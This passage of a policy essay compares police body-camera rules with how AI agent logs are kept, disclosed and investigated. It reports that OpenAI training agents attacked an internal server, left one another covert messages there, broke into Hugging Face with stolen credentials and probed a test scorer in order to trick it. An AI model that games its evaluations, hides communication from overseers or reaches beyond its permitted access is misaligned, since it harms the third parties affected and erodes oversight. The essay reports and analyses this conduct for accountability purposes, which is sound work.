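The clinic's scheduling agent probably wouldn't be covered, because booking appointments is not an obvious high-risk use, unlike deciding which emergency patients to treat first. For most everyday agents, the retention period depends on companies' own policies and contracts.

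### What developers keep

According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. The company could also keep them for as long as the law required. A court can override a company's deletion schedule, as one did when it ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs.

Anthropic's policy also had two retention periods, but unlike the police rules, it applied the longer one to misconduct by the user. When the scheduling agent mistakenly emails Dana Marsh's appointment to Daniel, nobody has broken the usage policy, so the log would be deleted after 30 days. A police department with the same rule would keep footage for two years if a citizen hit an officer, but delete it after a month if an officer hit a citizen. Agent logs should also be kept longer when the agent makes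 a mistake.

OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers zero data retention agreements, under which the developer stores nothing by default. A hospital or law firm may well want this to reduce the risk of data theft. Ezell and colleagues accept that without the data, a full investigation may be impossible. They suggest strict rules on who qualifies, which could reduce some kinds of incident, such as deliberate misuse.

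Strict eligibility would do less about accidents. A careful hospital could pass any check and still have an agent that confuses two patients. But a customer with a zero-retention agreement can usually keep its own log of what it sends and receives, and an AI company could reasonably require that log before offering such an agreement for sensitive work. Otherwise both companies can truthfully tell Dana Marsh that they have no record of what happened.

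Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers keep complete logs for a default period, which they don't specify, and extend it when an incident needs further investigation. They would also allow longer storage from the outset for riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions, making purchases through a user's accounts or viewing material about weapons. Police rules mostly base longer retention on what happens during an encounter. Setting longer retention in advance for a whole kind of work suits agents better, because nothing may seem wrong when an agent makes a mistake. The receptionist in the clinic case saw a confirmation and had no reason to flag anything.

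### Seventy-three days at OpenAI

An incident in 2026 shows how much the default retention period can matter. Agents that OpenAI was training broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) compiles the dates from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

The first relevant activity was on 8 May. An agent had an impossible task, because the task depended on a Google Drive link and the agent had no internet access. It attacked an internal server that stored software packages. The attack failed, but the agent discovered that it could write files there, and other agents later used the server to leave one another messages. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because an attacker had used them. OpenAI then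 realised that its own agents were the attacker.

There are 73 days from 8 May to 20 July. Suppose OpenAI had followed each rule in the table below and deleted every log entry as soon as that rule allowed. None of these rules governed OpenAI's training logs, so the table tests only the length of each retention period.

| Default period | When the entry of 8 May would go | Was it still there on 20 July? |
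|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, 14 days | 22 May | No, gone for 59 days |
| Nevada, 15 days | 23 May | No, gone for 58 days |
| Anthropic's 2025 default, 30 days | 7 June | No, gone for 43 days |
| Metropolitan Police, 31 days | 8 June | No, gone for 42 days |
| California, 60 days | 7 July | No, gone for 13 days |
| Illinois, 90 days | 6 August | Yes, with 17 days left |
| New Mexico, 120 days | 5 September | Yes, with 47 days left |
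| New Jersey, 180 days | 4 November | Yes, with 107 days left |
| EU AI Act, six months | 8 November | Yes, with 111 days left |

Under the 30-day rule, OpenAI's log on 20 July would have gone back only to 20 June. Investigators would have seen agents using the server as a shared message board, but not that an impossible task had led the first of them to it. They could easily have blamed the newest model and left the faulty task in place. OpenAI evidently still had records from 8 May, because it could describe what happened that day.

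An early hold can make up for a short default retention period. On 4 July, 57 days after the first attempt, the agents' activity overloaded the server and caused an outage. If OpenAI had kept logs for California's 60 days and placed a hold on all related logs that day, it would have saved the 8 May entry three days before it was due to expire. Under the 30-day rule, the entry would already have been gone.

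OpenAI responded to the outage by revoking the compromised credentials, fixing the flaw and deleting the agents' messages. Clearing the messages from the server made sense because later agents could learn from them, but they were also evidence of what the agents had been doing. A hold rule should require the custodian to copy such material before removing it. An outage caused by an agent should trigger the hold even if nobody yet suspects an attack on another company.

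Ninety days was enough in this case, but OpenAI learned of the connection partly by luck, through a conversation about credentials. A less conspicuous intrusion could have gone unnoticed for much longer. The start of the retention period also matters. New Jersey counts from the day of the recording, which works for a police encounter that lasts an hour. Agents that read one another's messages over several weeks are harder to divide into separate recordings. For them, the period should start when the last connected run ends. Otherwise, the custodian will delete the earliest records while the agents are still adding new ones.

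### The police report with no first draft

Police already use Draft One, an Axon product that uses a variant of ChatGPT to write police reports from body-camera audio, but not video. The officer receives a draft with bracketed gaps for further details, corrects it, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and pastes the text into the agency's records system. The draft disappears when the officer closes the window.

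In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated Draft One using police records and Axon's manuals. It found that the system saved neither the first draft nor any later version, so nobody could tell afterwards which words came from the software and which from the officer. Under the two-tier rules, an agency would keep the footage of an arrest for years and would also keep the final report, but it would have no record of how one was turned into the other. It would be as if the clinic kept the receptionist's request and the agent's final answer but none of the entries between them.

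The missing draft could matter in court. Suppose a report describes a suspect making "a threatening gesture". The software had only the audio, so either the officer added the gesture from memory or the software guessed it from what people said. A defence lawyer would question the officer differently in each case. Running the same audio through Draft One again might not show which happened, since the software could produce different text.

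An Axon product manager told a panel discussion that the deletion of drafts was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors. Another Axon manager pointed out that officers who write in a word processor don't have to save every draft. EFF replied that a word-processed draft contains one person's thoughts, whereas a Draft One report combines the work of the officer and of Axon's software. EFF has the better argument. An officer's deleted sentences show a person changing their mind, but the software's first draft is the only evidence of how much the officer corrected. If disclosing that draft would cause difficulties, that is also a reason to think the defence might need it.

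Police agencies had trouble even identifying which reports Draft One had helped to write. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months by searching for a notice it required in every such report. But Axon kept an internal record of which reports used the product, and exported the data for a Colorado department that was struggling with a journalist's request.

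California and Utah both require police reports to disclose the use of AI. In Utah, a defence lawyer who sees the disclosure will know to ask about the draft, but the agency may not have kept it. California's SB 524, which became law in October 2025, also requires the agency to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report. EFF concluded that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply with SB 524. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused to accept any reports written with AI.

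California's rule needs no fixed number of days, because the draft must be kept as long as the document that came from it. This rule would also suit agents whose work ends up in a lasting record, such as a medical file or a benefits decision. If an agent helps to refuse a disabled man's claim and he appeals a year later, the office will still have the refusal, and it should still have the log of the agent's work on the claim. The log may also contain other people's files that the agent opened by mistake, and the office has much less reason to keep copies of those that long.

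## What may people who appear in a record, or were harmed, see?

A record does little to help the people in it unless they can see it. U.S. state laws differ on whether people in body-camera footage may watch it, get a copy or object when others want to see it. North Carolina's law on these questions is strict and unusually detailed.

### Watching without a copy in North Carolina

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Law enforcement agency recordings* distinguishes between "disclosure" and "release" of footage. Disclosure means letting someone watch or listen to a recording at a time and place the police choose. Release means providing a copy, even to one person.

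Anyone whose image or voice is in a recording may ask to view it, whether they are a bystander or the driver an officer stopped. A parent, guardian, spouse or lawyer can ask on someone's behalf, but needs that person's consent if the person is a capable adult. If the person has died, the right passes to the estate's representative, the spouse, a parent, an adult child, the dead person's lawyer, or the parent or guardian of a surviving minor child. Siblings and unmarried partners do not qualify through that relationship alone.

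The police may refuse. They can consider whether the person is entitled to ask, whether the footage contains legally confidential information or very sensitive personal details, and whether showing it could harm someone's reputation or safety. They can also consider any serious threat to the administration of justice and the need to protect an investigation, even an inactive or potential one. If they refuse, or three business days pass without a viewing, the person can go to court, but the judge can order a viewing only if the police abused their discretion.

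The reputation factor is the most worrying of these. Footage of an officer beating someone will harm the officer's reputation, and the law doesn't exclude that kind of harm. In 2019 the state's Court of Appeals wrote that people in a video have "an absolute right to view the footage". But TREC's *Body-Worn Cameras* (2020), a staff memo for the state's task force on racial equity in criminal justice, notes that nobody appears to have litigated how far the right goes. The statute's wording suggests that the right is well short of absolute.

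A copy requires a court order. Even a police chief who wants to share footage with reporters must get one, according to the UNC School of Government. The North Carolina Bar Association's *The Law on Tape* warns that a lawyer's subpoena is not enough. A person in the footage can petition without paying a filing fee. The judge must consider eight standards, five of which repeat the reasons for refusing a viewing. The other three are whether a copy would advance a compelling public interest, whether the person wants evidence for a court case, and whether there is good cause to release the whole recording. The judge may watch the footage privately, must limit the copy to the relevant parts, and can attach conditions. The court cannot award attorneys' fees, so a person who wins still pays their own lawyer.

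Nancy La Vigne of the Urban Institute, a research organisation, partly defended the law when the governor signed it in 2016. Connecticut Public's *State Laws Restrict Release Of Police Body Cam Footage* reproduces an interview in which she pointed out that police in most states could already withhold footage through loopholes in public records law, and that few states told people how to get access. A known procedure is better than an unwritten one, but it would be better still if the police did not make the first decision about footage of themselves.

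### What changed after 2016

The legislature has amended the law twice. The 2019 amendment mainly concerned the police's own use of footage and let them share recordings to find a missing or abducted person, according to the UNC School of Government's *Public Records/Release LEO Recordings* (2019).

The 2021 amendment matters more to families because it created a separate process for footage that shows a death or serious bodily injury. The injured person, or the next of kin of someone who died, sends the police a notarised form. The police then have three business days to file a petition in court and give the judge the recording. The judge watches it and decides within another seven business days whether the family may see it now, later or not at all, and whether to edit it first. A family should have an answer within two weeks. If the judge refuses in order to protect an investigation, the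 court must hold another hearing within 20 business days.

This moves the decision from the police to a judge, but the judge weighs the same six factors the police would have. Anyone who copies the footage during the viewing commits a misdemeanour, and anyone who knowingly passes a copy on commits a felony. A mother who filmed the screen while watching footage of her son's death, then sent the clip to a journalist, could be convicted of both.

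| Person | Can they view the footage? | Can they get a copy? | Does the law give them notice when someone else asks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person filmed, including a bystander | If the police agree, or a judge finds an abuse of discretion | By court order | No |
| Person seriously injured on camera | If a judge agrees, within about two weeks | By court order | No |
| Next of kin, where the footage shows the death | If a judge agrees, within about two weeks | By court order | No |
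| Person harmed off camera | No right to ask for a viewing | By court order, in a lawsuit that anyone may bring | No |
| Officer filmed | Through the agency, for police purposes | Through the agency, for police purposes | Yes, with a chance to be heard |

The last column is hard to justify. Suppose a newspaper asks a court for video of an arrest inside a woman's home. The officers in the video will hear about the request and can argue against it, but the law doesn't require anyone to tell the woman.

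### Families first, and a chance to object

Colorado's 2020 police reform law gives the family of a person who died an earlier look. As TREC summarises it, the family or another representative may receive and review the recording before the public sees it. New York City's police adopted a similar courtesy that year: at least 24 hours before they publish video of a critical incident, they notify the person they acted against, or that person's family, as well as the officers in the video. A day is not long, but it means that a father need not learn how his son died from the evening news. (How soon police must publish such video is a separate question.)

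Colorado also lets a victim or the victim's representative ask that the recording not be released. The request isn't binding, and probably can't be, because a veto would give the police a reason to press a frightened or grieving family to use it.

Minnesota treats other people in the footage more fairly than North Carolina, where a bystander's privacy can be a reason to deny an injured person a copy. In Minnesota, anyone in a recording may see it and receive a copy, but the police may hide the identity of anyone else who hasn't consented. When footage of a shooting or of force that caused substantial injury becomes public, the police must obscure any civilian who does not consent, but the event itself stays in the video.

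North Carolina's compromise, which lets people view footage but not copy it, would also work poorly for agent logs. A man who watches a video of his own arrest understands most of it the first time, but few people could make sense of several hundred tool calls in a company's office. Most would need to take a copy of the relevant entries to someone who could.

### What data protection law gives each person

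No law specifically gives people a right to see agent logs. In Europe and California, they can use a more general right to ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. What they get depends on how they came to be in the log.

In the European Union, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets Dana Marsh ask the clinic whether it has used her data, for what purpose, where the data came from and who received it. She can also get a copy of the data. The clinic must normally answer within a month, or within three if the request is complex. She doesn't need an account with the software company, because the clinic decided to use the data and is responsible for that use.

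The EU's Court of Justice has made this right more useful for logs. In 2023 it ruled that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully and include enough of the surrounding document to make the data understandable. In a case about a Finnish bank that year, it ruled that a customer could learn when and why staff had looked at the customer's data, but usually not which employees had looked. By the same reasoning, Dana could probably learn when and why the agent searched for her.

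But the GDPR gives her a right to her own data, and the log's most useful entries are only partly about her. The best clue to what went wrong is the agent's reasoning about which address to use, but that is mostly about Daniel, and the clinic may withhold his data to protect his rights. The system instructions aren't about any patient, so Article 15 doesn't cover them, and the software company could withhold them without claiming a trade secret. If a company does claim secrecy for the workings of an automated decision, a 2025 ruling of the same court requires it to show the material to a regulator or judge, who weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access. The same procedure would be sensible for secrets in agent logs.

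As the user, the receptionist can more easily ask for the request she wrote and any other data about her. But giving the agent a task doesn't entitle her to everything it found. If she could get the whole log by asking for her own data, she would also get both patients' dates of birth.

California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents a similar right to know the specific personal information a business has collected about them. The business has 45 days to answer and can take another 45. The law covers only for-profit businesses that are above a certain size or trade heavily in data, so it leaves out government offices and most charities. It also exempts medical information that health privacy laws already cover, which would exclude most of the clinic's log. A company that processes data for another business can refer the person to that business. Like the GDPR, the Act protects other people's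 rights and, within limits, trade secrets.

Both laws require some proof of identity, which is harder to give for someone who is only named in the record of another person's agent run. Unlike the user, they have no account to log in to, and the company may not be able to tell them apart from others with the same name. California forbids businesses to make people open an account just to submit a request, but a business may still refuse to send the data if it cannot verify who they are.

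| Person | In the clinic case | What they could ask for | What they would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who gave the task | The receptionist | Her own request and other data about her | The patients' data, the system instructions |
| Third party whose data the agent handled | Dana and Daniel Marsh | Data about themselves, its source and who received it | Each other's data, the system instructions |
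| Person harmed but absent from the log | A patient who can't get an urgent appointment because the agent deleted the free slots | Nothing about the agent's run | The whole log, unless they sue |

Companies can be harmed too, but the GDPR gives rights only to individuals. Hugging Face therefore could not have used Article 15 to ask what OpenAI's agents had done when they broke into its systems.

### The dispute over a dead man's chats

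A lawsuit in California shows that ordinary access rights can fail the person with the most at stake. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, in the Connecticut house they shared. He had spent months talking to ChatGPT. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the chatbot had affirmed his beliefs that his mother was watching him and had tried to poison him. Adams had never used ChatGPT. The case involves a chatbot, but the same problem would arise if an agent had acted on those beliefs.

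Soelberg had posted hours of video of himself scrolling through his conversations with ChatGPT. The public conversations include no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself, so the unpublished ones could matter a great deal. Adams's estate asked OpenAI for the full history, and OpenAI declined, according to the estate's December 2025 lawsuit. TechBriefly's *Estate sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother* (2025) reports that the company cited a separate confidentiality agreement. OpenAI publicly called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and promised to review the filings, but did not address the merits.

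On 3 February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined the estate's suit with 11 other cases against OpenAI, over the estate's objection, and paused all of them until a single judge was assigned. During the pause, neither side could file a motion to force the other to hand over evidence, but both still had to discuss existing disagreements about evidence in good faith. The order did not decide whether the estate should get the chats.

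Soelberg's estate is suing separately in federal court over his suicide. In April a judge refused to halt that case, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His estate may have the stronger claim to the conversations, because he was the user. The website veda.ng describes a 2017 Massachusetts ruling that a federal law, the Stored Communications Act, did not bar Yahoo from giving a dead man's emails to his estate's representatives, who could consent for him. The ruling did not force Yahoo to share them. Adams's estate cannot consent for Soelberg, who killed her. European law would not obviously help either, since the GDPR does not cover the dead and leaves rules about their data to each country.

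It isn't clear that the Stored Communications Act protects these records. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* argues that the Act probably prevents civil litigants from subpoenaing chats directly from AI companies. But on 3 December 2026 a federal judge found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Victims of a school shooting in British Columbia, their families and the province are suing OpenAI over the attacker's use of the chatbot, and OpenAI wanted to keep the chats in the case sealed. The ruling was about sealing, not subpoenas, so it weakens the company's argument but doesn't defeat it.

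OpenAI also cited British Columbia's privacy law in that case. The judge noted that the province opposed the sealing and that, in more than a month, no person or body there had claimed a privacy interest. Custodians often have their own reasons to keep a record private, and citing someone else's privacy is convenient for them. A court should ask the people whose privacy is at stake, if it can find them.

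North Carolina's rule would not fit Adams's case well, because her image and voice are not in the record. For agent logs and chats, the test should be whether the record is about a person or shows how they came to be harmed. Adams's estate has a strong claim to the conversations about her and to those that show what her son was planning, but a much weaker claim to months of unrelated talk about his health. North Carolina's requirement to hand over only the relevant parts would help here, as long as someone other than OpenAI chooses them.

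### A right to ask is worth little to someone who doesn't know

People stopped by the police usually know it happened and can often see which force the officers belong to. People harmed by an agent may not know that anything happened or which organization was using the agent. If Daniel ignores the misdirected email, Dana may never hear of it. If she does, she will probably blame the receptionist. She could use her right of access only if she already suspected the clinic, and even then she would not know to ask about an agent.

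A stalking case from April 2026 shows that what a harmed person finds out can depend on luck. *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (Moghaddas, 2026) gives an anonymous woman's account of how her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write dozens of false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. OpenAI had banned his account in August 2025 for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons", rejected his first appeal, and restored the account the next day. The woman found out only because he blind-copied her on his emails to the company. When she reported him in November, OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more.

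She asked the court for his chat logs and for an order that OpenAI warn any other potential victims named in them. OpenAI had agreed only to suspend his account and take some steps against new ones. The judge ordered the company to give the logs to her lawyers by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. This helped her because she had found out enough to sue, but anyone else named in the logs would have needed the warning.

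Some laws already require notification. Under the GDPR, an organisation that leaks personal data must tell the people affected if the leak is likely to put them at high risk. American health privacy rules require clinics to tell patients about most leaks of their records within 60 days of discovering them. But these rules cover only data leaks, so they would not require anyone to tell the patient who lost an urgent appointment. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers more kinds of harm and requires serious incidents to be reported to the authorities, but it does not require anyone to tell the victim.

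Some logs are kept for less than sixty days, so the clinic should place a hold on the log as soon as it discovers the mistake. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, Dana can already require the clinic to keep data it would otherwise delete if she needs it for a legal claim, but only once she knows about the email.

A broad duty to notify everyone named in a log would expose many private conversations and frighten people for no reason, because users say angry things about former partners and colleagues to chatbots. A company might also have to read far more of its users' logs to find anyone worth warning. The duty for conversations should probably be limited to credible threats against someone the company can identify. The case for notice is stronger once an agent has sent an email, deleted a file or refused a claim, because the action has affected an outsider and the notice need not reveal what the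 user was thinking.

The hardest part is deciding when the duty to notify begins. If it begins only when a company knows of the harm, the company has a reason not to look for it. The duty should also begin when the company gets a clear warning, such as a reply from Daniel saying he has received someone else's appointment. The clinic should send the notice because it has Dana's address and she knows its name, and the software company should have to tell the clinic about any fault it finds. Dana needs to know that an agent sent the email, who ran the agent, what the email disclosed and how long the log will be kept. The clinic can tell her all of this without mentioning Daniel's physiotherapy.

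## What may investigators, courts and outside assessors see?

People harmed by an agent can usually see only the parts of its log that concern them, so somebody else has to examine the rest. For police footage, this is often a civilian oversight board, a public body outside the department that investigates complaints about officers. Some boards have to ask the police for footage, while others can search for it themselves.

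### Asking for footage in New York and Chicago

New York City's Civilian Complaint Review Board has to request body-camera footage from the police department. The city charter obliges the department to cooperate and supply the records the board needs, but the department searches for the footage itself and decides when to send what it finds. In Chicago, investigators at the Civilian Office of Police Accountability have direct access to the police department's footage.

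New York's arrangement failed after an officer shot and killed Kawaski Trawick in his Bronx apartment in April 2019. The police kept the footage from the board for more than 18 months while they finished their own investigation, and New York generally allows only 18 months to bring disciplinary charges against an officer. A police department judge later found that the board had charged the two officers involved too late, and in 2024 the police commissioner declined to discipline them. The delay had the same effect as refusing the board's request. Members of the City Council have since proposed giving the board direct access.

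Direct access also helps when the police say no video exists. A Chicago investigator can check, but a New York investigator mostly has to rely on the department's answer. The drawback is that a board's staff could browse videos that nobody has complained about, though audit trails should deter this.

Outsiders who investigate AI agents usually have less power to obtain records than New York's board does. They have to ask the company for its logs, and no charter requires the company to provide them.

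### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders examine what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, joined them under contract. The three planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total.

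OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search is likely to miss agents that helped in ways nobody had thought of. For the last visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, from every run that a simple search could connect to the message board the agents had secretly set up. In total, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also tested how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one.

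Three people could not read all this in six days. Each would have had to finish about 72 transcripts a day, and many ran to millions of tokens (the short chunks of text that a model processes). The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

The investigators warn that these AI readers had much worse judgement than human researchers and that their work was hard to check. The main one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the incident, and 122 of the transcripts in the larger set were its own. A police board would not ask an officer involved in an incident to pick out the important minutes of video. The investigators may have had no practical alternative in six days, but a longer inquiry could have repeated the work with another company's model.

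OpenAI let the investigators examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. It explained that a model had first gained administrator access to the internal server on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. This period is sensible for describing the attack but too short to explain it. The impossible task that first led an agent to the server dates from 8 May, seven weeks earlier, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

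The two sides agreed on seven questions. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

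In late July, METR published a list of what a full investigation of an agent incident would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list. The table compares it with what OpenAI provided, which was less than METR had wanted.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model that did most of the damage |
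| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. Deactivating a dangerous model may well have been prudent, but it meant nobody could rerun the model under slightly different conditions to see what had caused its behavior. According to METR, a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The inquiry at OpenAI was narrow and left the most useful question, how training had produced such agents, to OpenAI itself.

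### The right to redact, and what it does to independence

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

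Whether an agent meant to deceive someone can depend on a few words in its logs. A reader who sees only the investigators' paraphrase of those words has no basis for disagreeing with their interpretation.

Critics argued that an inquiry on these terms did not count as independent. The company under investigation had set the dates, supplied the records and computing credits, and kept the right to redact the result. It could also decline to invite METR next time, so an investigator would have a reason to be lenient even if the company redacted nothing.

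Wijk and colleagues acknowledged this pressure, writing that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies and that a bad experience might discourage companies from letting outsiders investigate serious incidents. These concerns affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. But they stood by their conclusions and thought OpenAI had set a strong precedent by sharing so much during a live investigation.

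The critics are right about the terms. An investigator who worries about the next invitation can't be as independent as a court or an auditor should be. But the report was still useful, because the alternative in August was to rely on OpenAI's own account. The early account was that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The transcripts suggested instead that they were mostly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. That changes what OpenAI needs to fix, and outsiders could not have found it without the chains of thought.

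Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) partly answers the critics in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions instead of trusting the investigators' judgement. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, people with less to gain from fast AI development could help set standards, and it would be easier to tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra concedes that the OpenAI report fell short of this ideal because it described the investigators' methods but did not include their prompts or code.

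Publishing evidence addresses the worry about investigators who are friendly to the company, but only if the company doesn't choose which evidence they publish. METR had already accepted a similar condition for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies shared internal models and other confidential information, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what METR could disclose.

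### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators could instead see this information and publish their conclusions.

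The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

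These terms are much better than the ones at OpenAI in the summer. Because the categories are fixed in advance, the company can't declare something confidential after learning that it is embarrassing. People like Dana and Daniel Marsh would also want customer data protected, since an assessor rarely needs their names.

The first large report was more heavily redacted than those terms might suggest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said this information was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster.

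METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Under an approach to risk assessment it set out in October, it could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help competitors, and faster competition could be dangerous. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore had to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they could not see, which is what Cotra had hoped to avoid. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could have checked that interpretation without publishing anything.

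Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also too small to do the job, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor.

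The point about withdrawal is the hardest to answer. Stricter rules about friendships would help, but few people can competently investigate an advanced AI model, and many of them know one another. Bringing in a large firm doesn't obviously solve the problem either. Anthropic has also engaged the consulting company Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A firm with that much invested alongside Anthropic may find it harder to withdraw than a nonprofit that takes no fee. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

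### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, the company named its first four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. The table compares the known terms of two of the others with METR's.

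| Assessor | Staff and time | What the company may have removed | What the assessor may say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | 3 people, 6 days | Any non-public information | The scope and terms; redactions in agreed words |
| METR at Anthropic, as announced in October | 6 people, ongoing | Narrow categories, set in advance | Whether the redactions are justified |
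| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks from early December | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, can examine a few models, selected tests and many transcripts from past training and testing. Transluce takes no payment. It can ask for more access, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. This would be a good rule for police oversight too, because New Yorkers would not have to wait for a scandal to learn how long the department had delayed answering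 each request.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious weakness. An unreleased internal model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so under these terms Transluce could not have published its findings about that model. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access. The committee may be a useful check on OpenAI's managers, but it can't replace public scrutiny.

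Assessors also learn a lot from conversations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

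Apollo's rule about publishing what employees tell it is more defensible. Apollo can't publish such information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). This keeps office rumours out of the report, but it could also keep out an employee's true warning if there is no written record of it. Apollo may still say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

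Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work could make models safer, but the public should not count it as oversight.

METR has more freedom at OpenAI than it had in the summer. It can set its own priorities in looking for misbehaviour, but only within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test the monitors meant to catch misbehaving agents, following a proposal METR published in October. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise.

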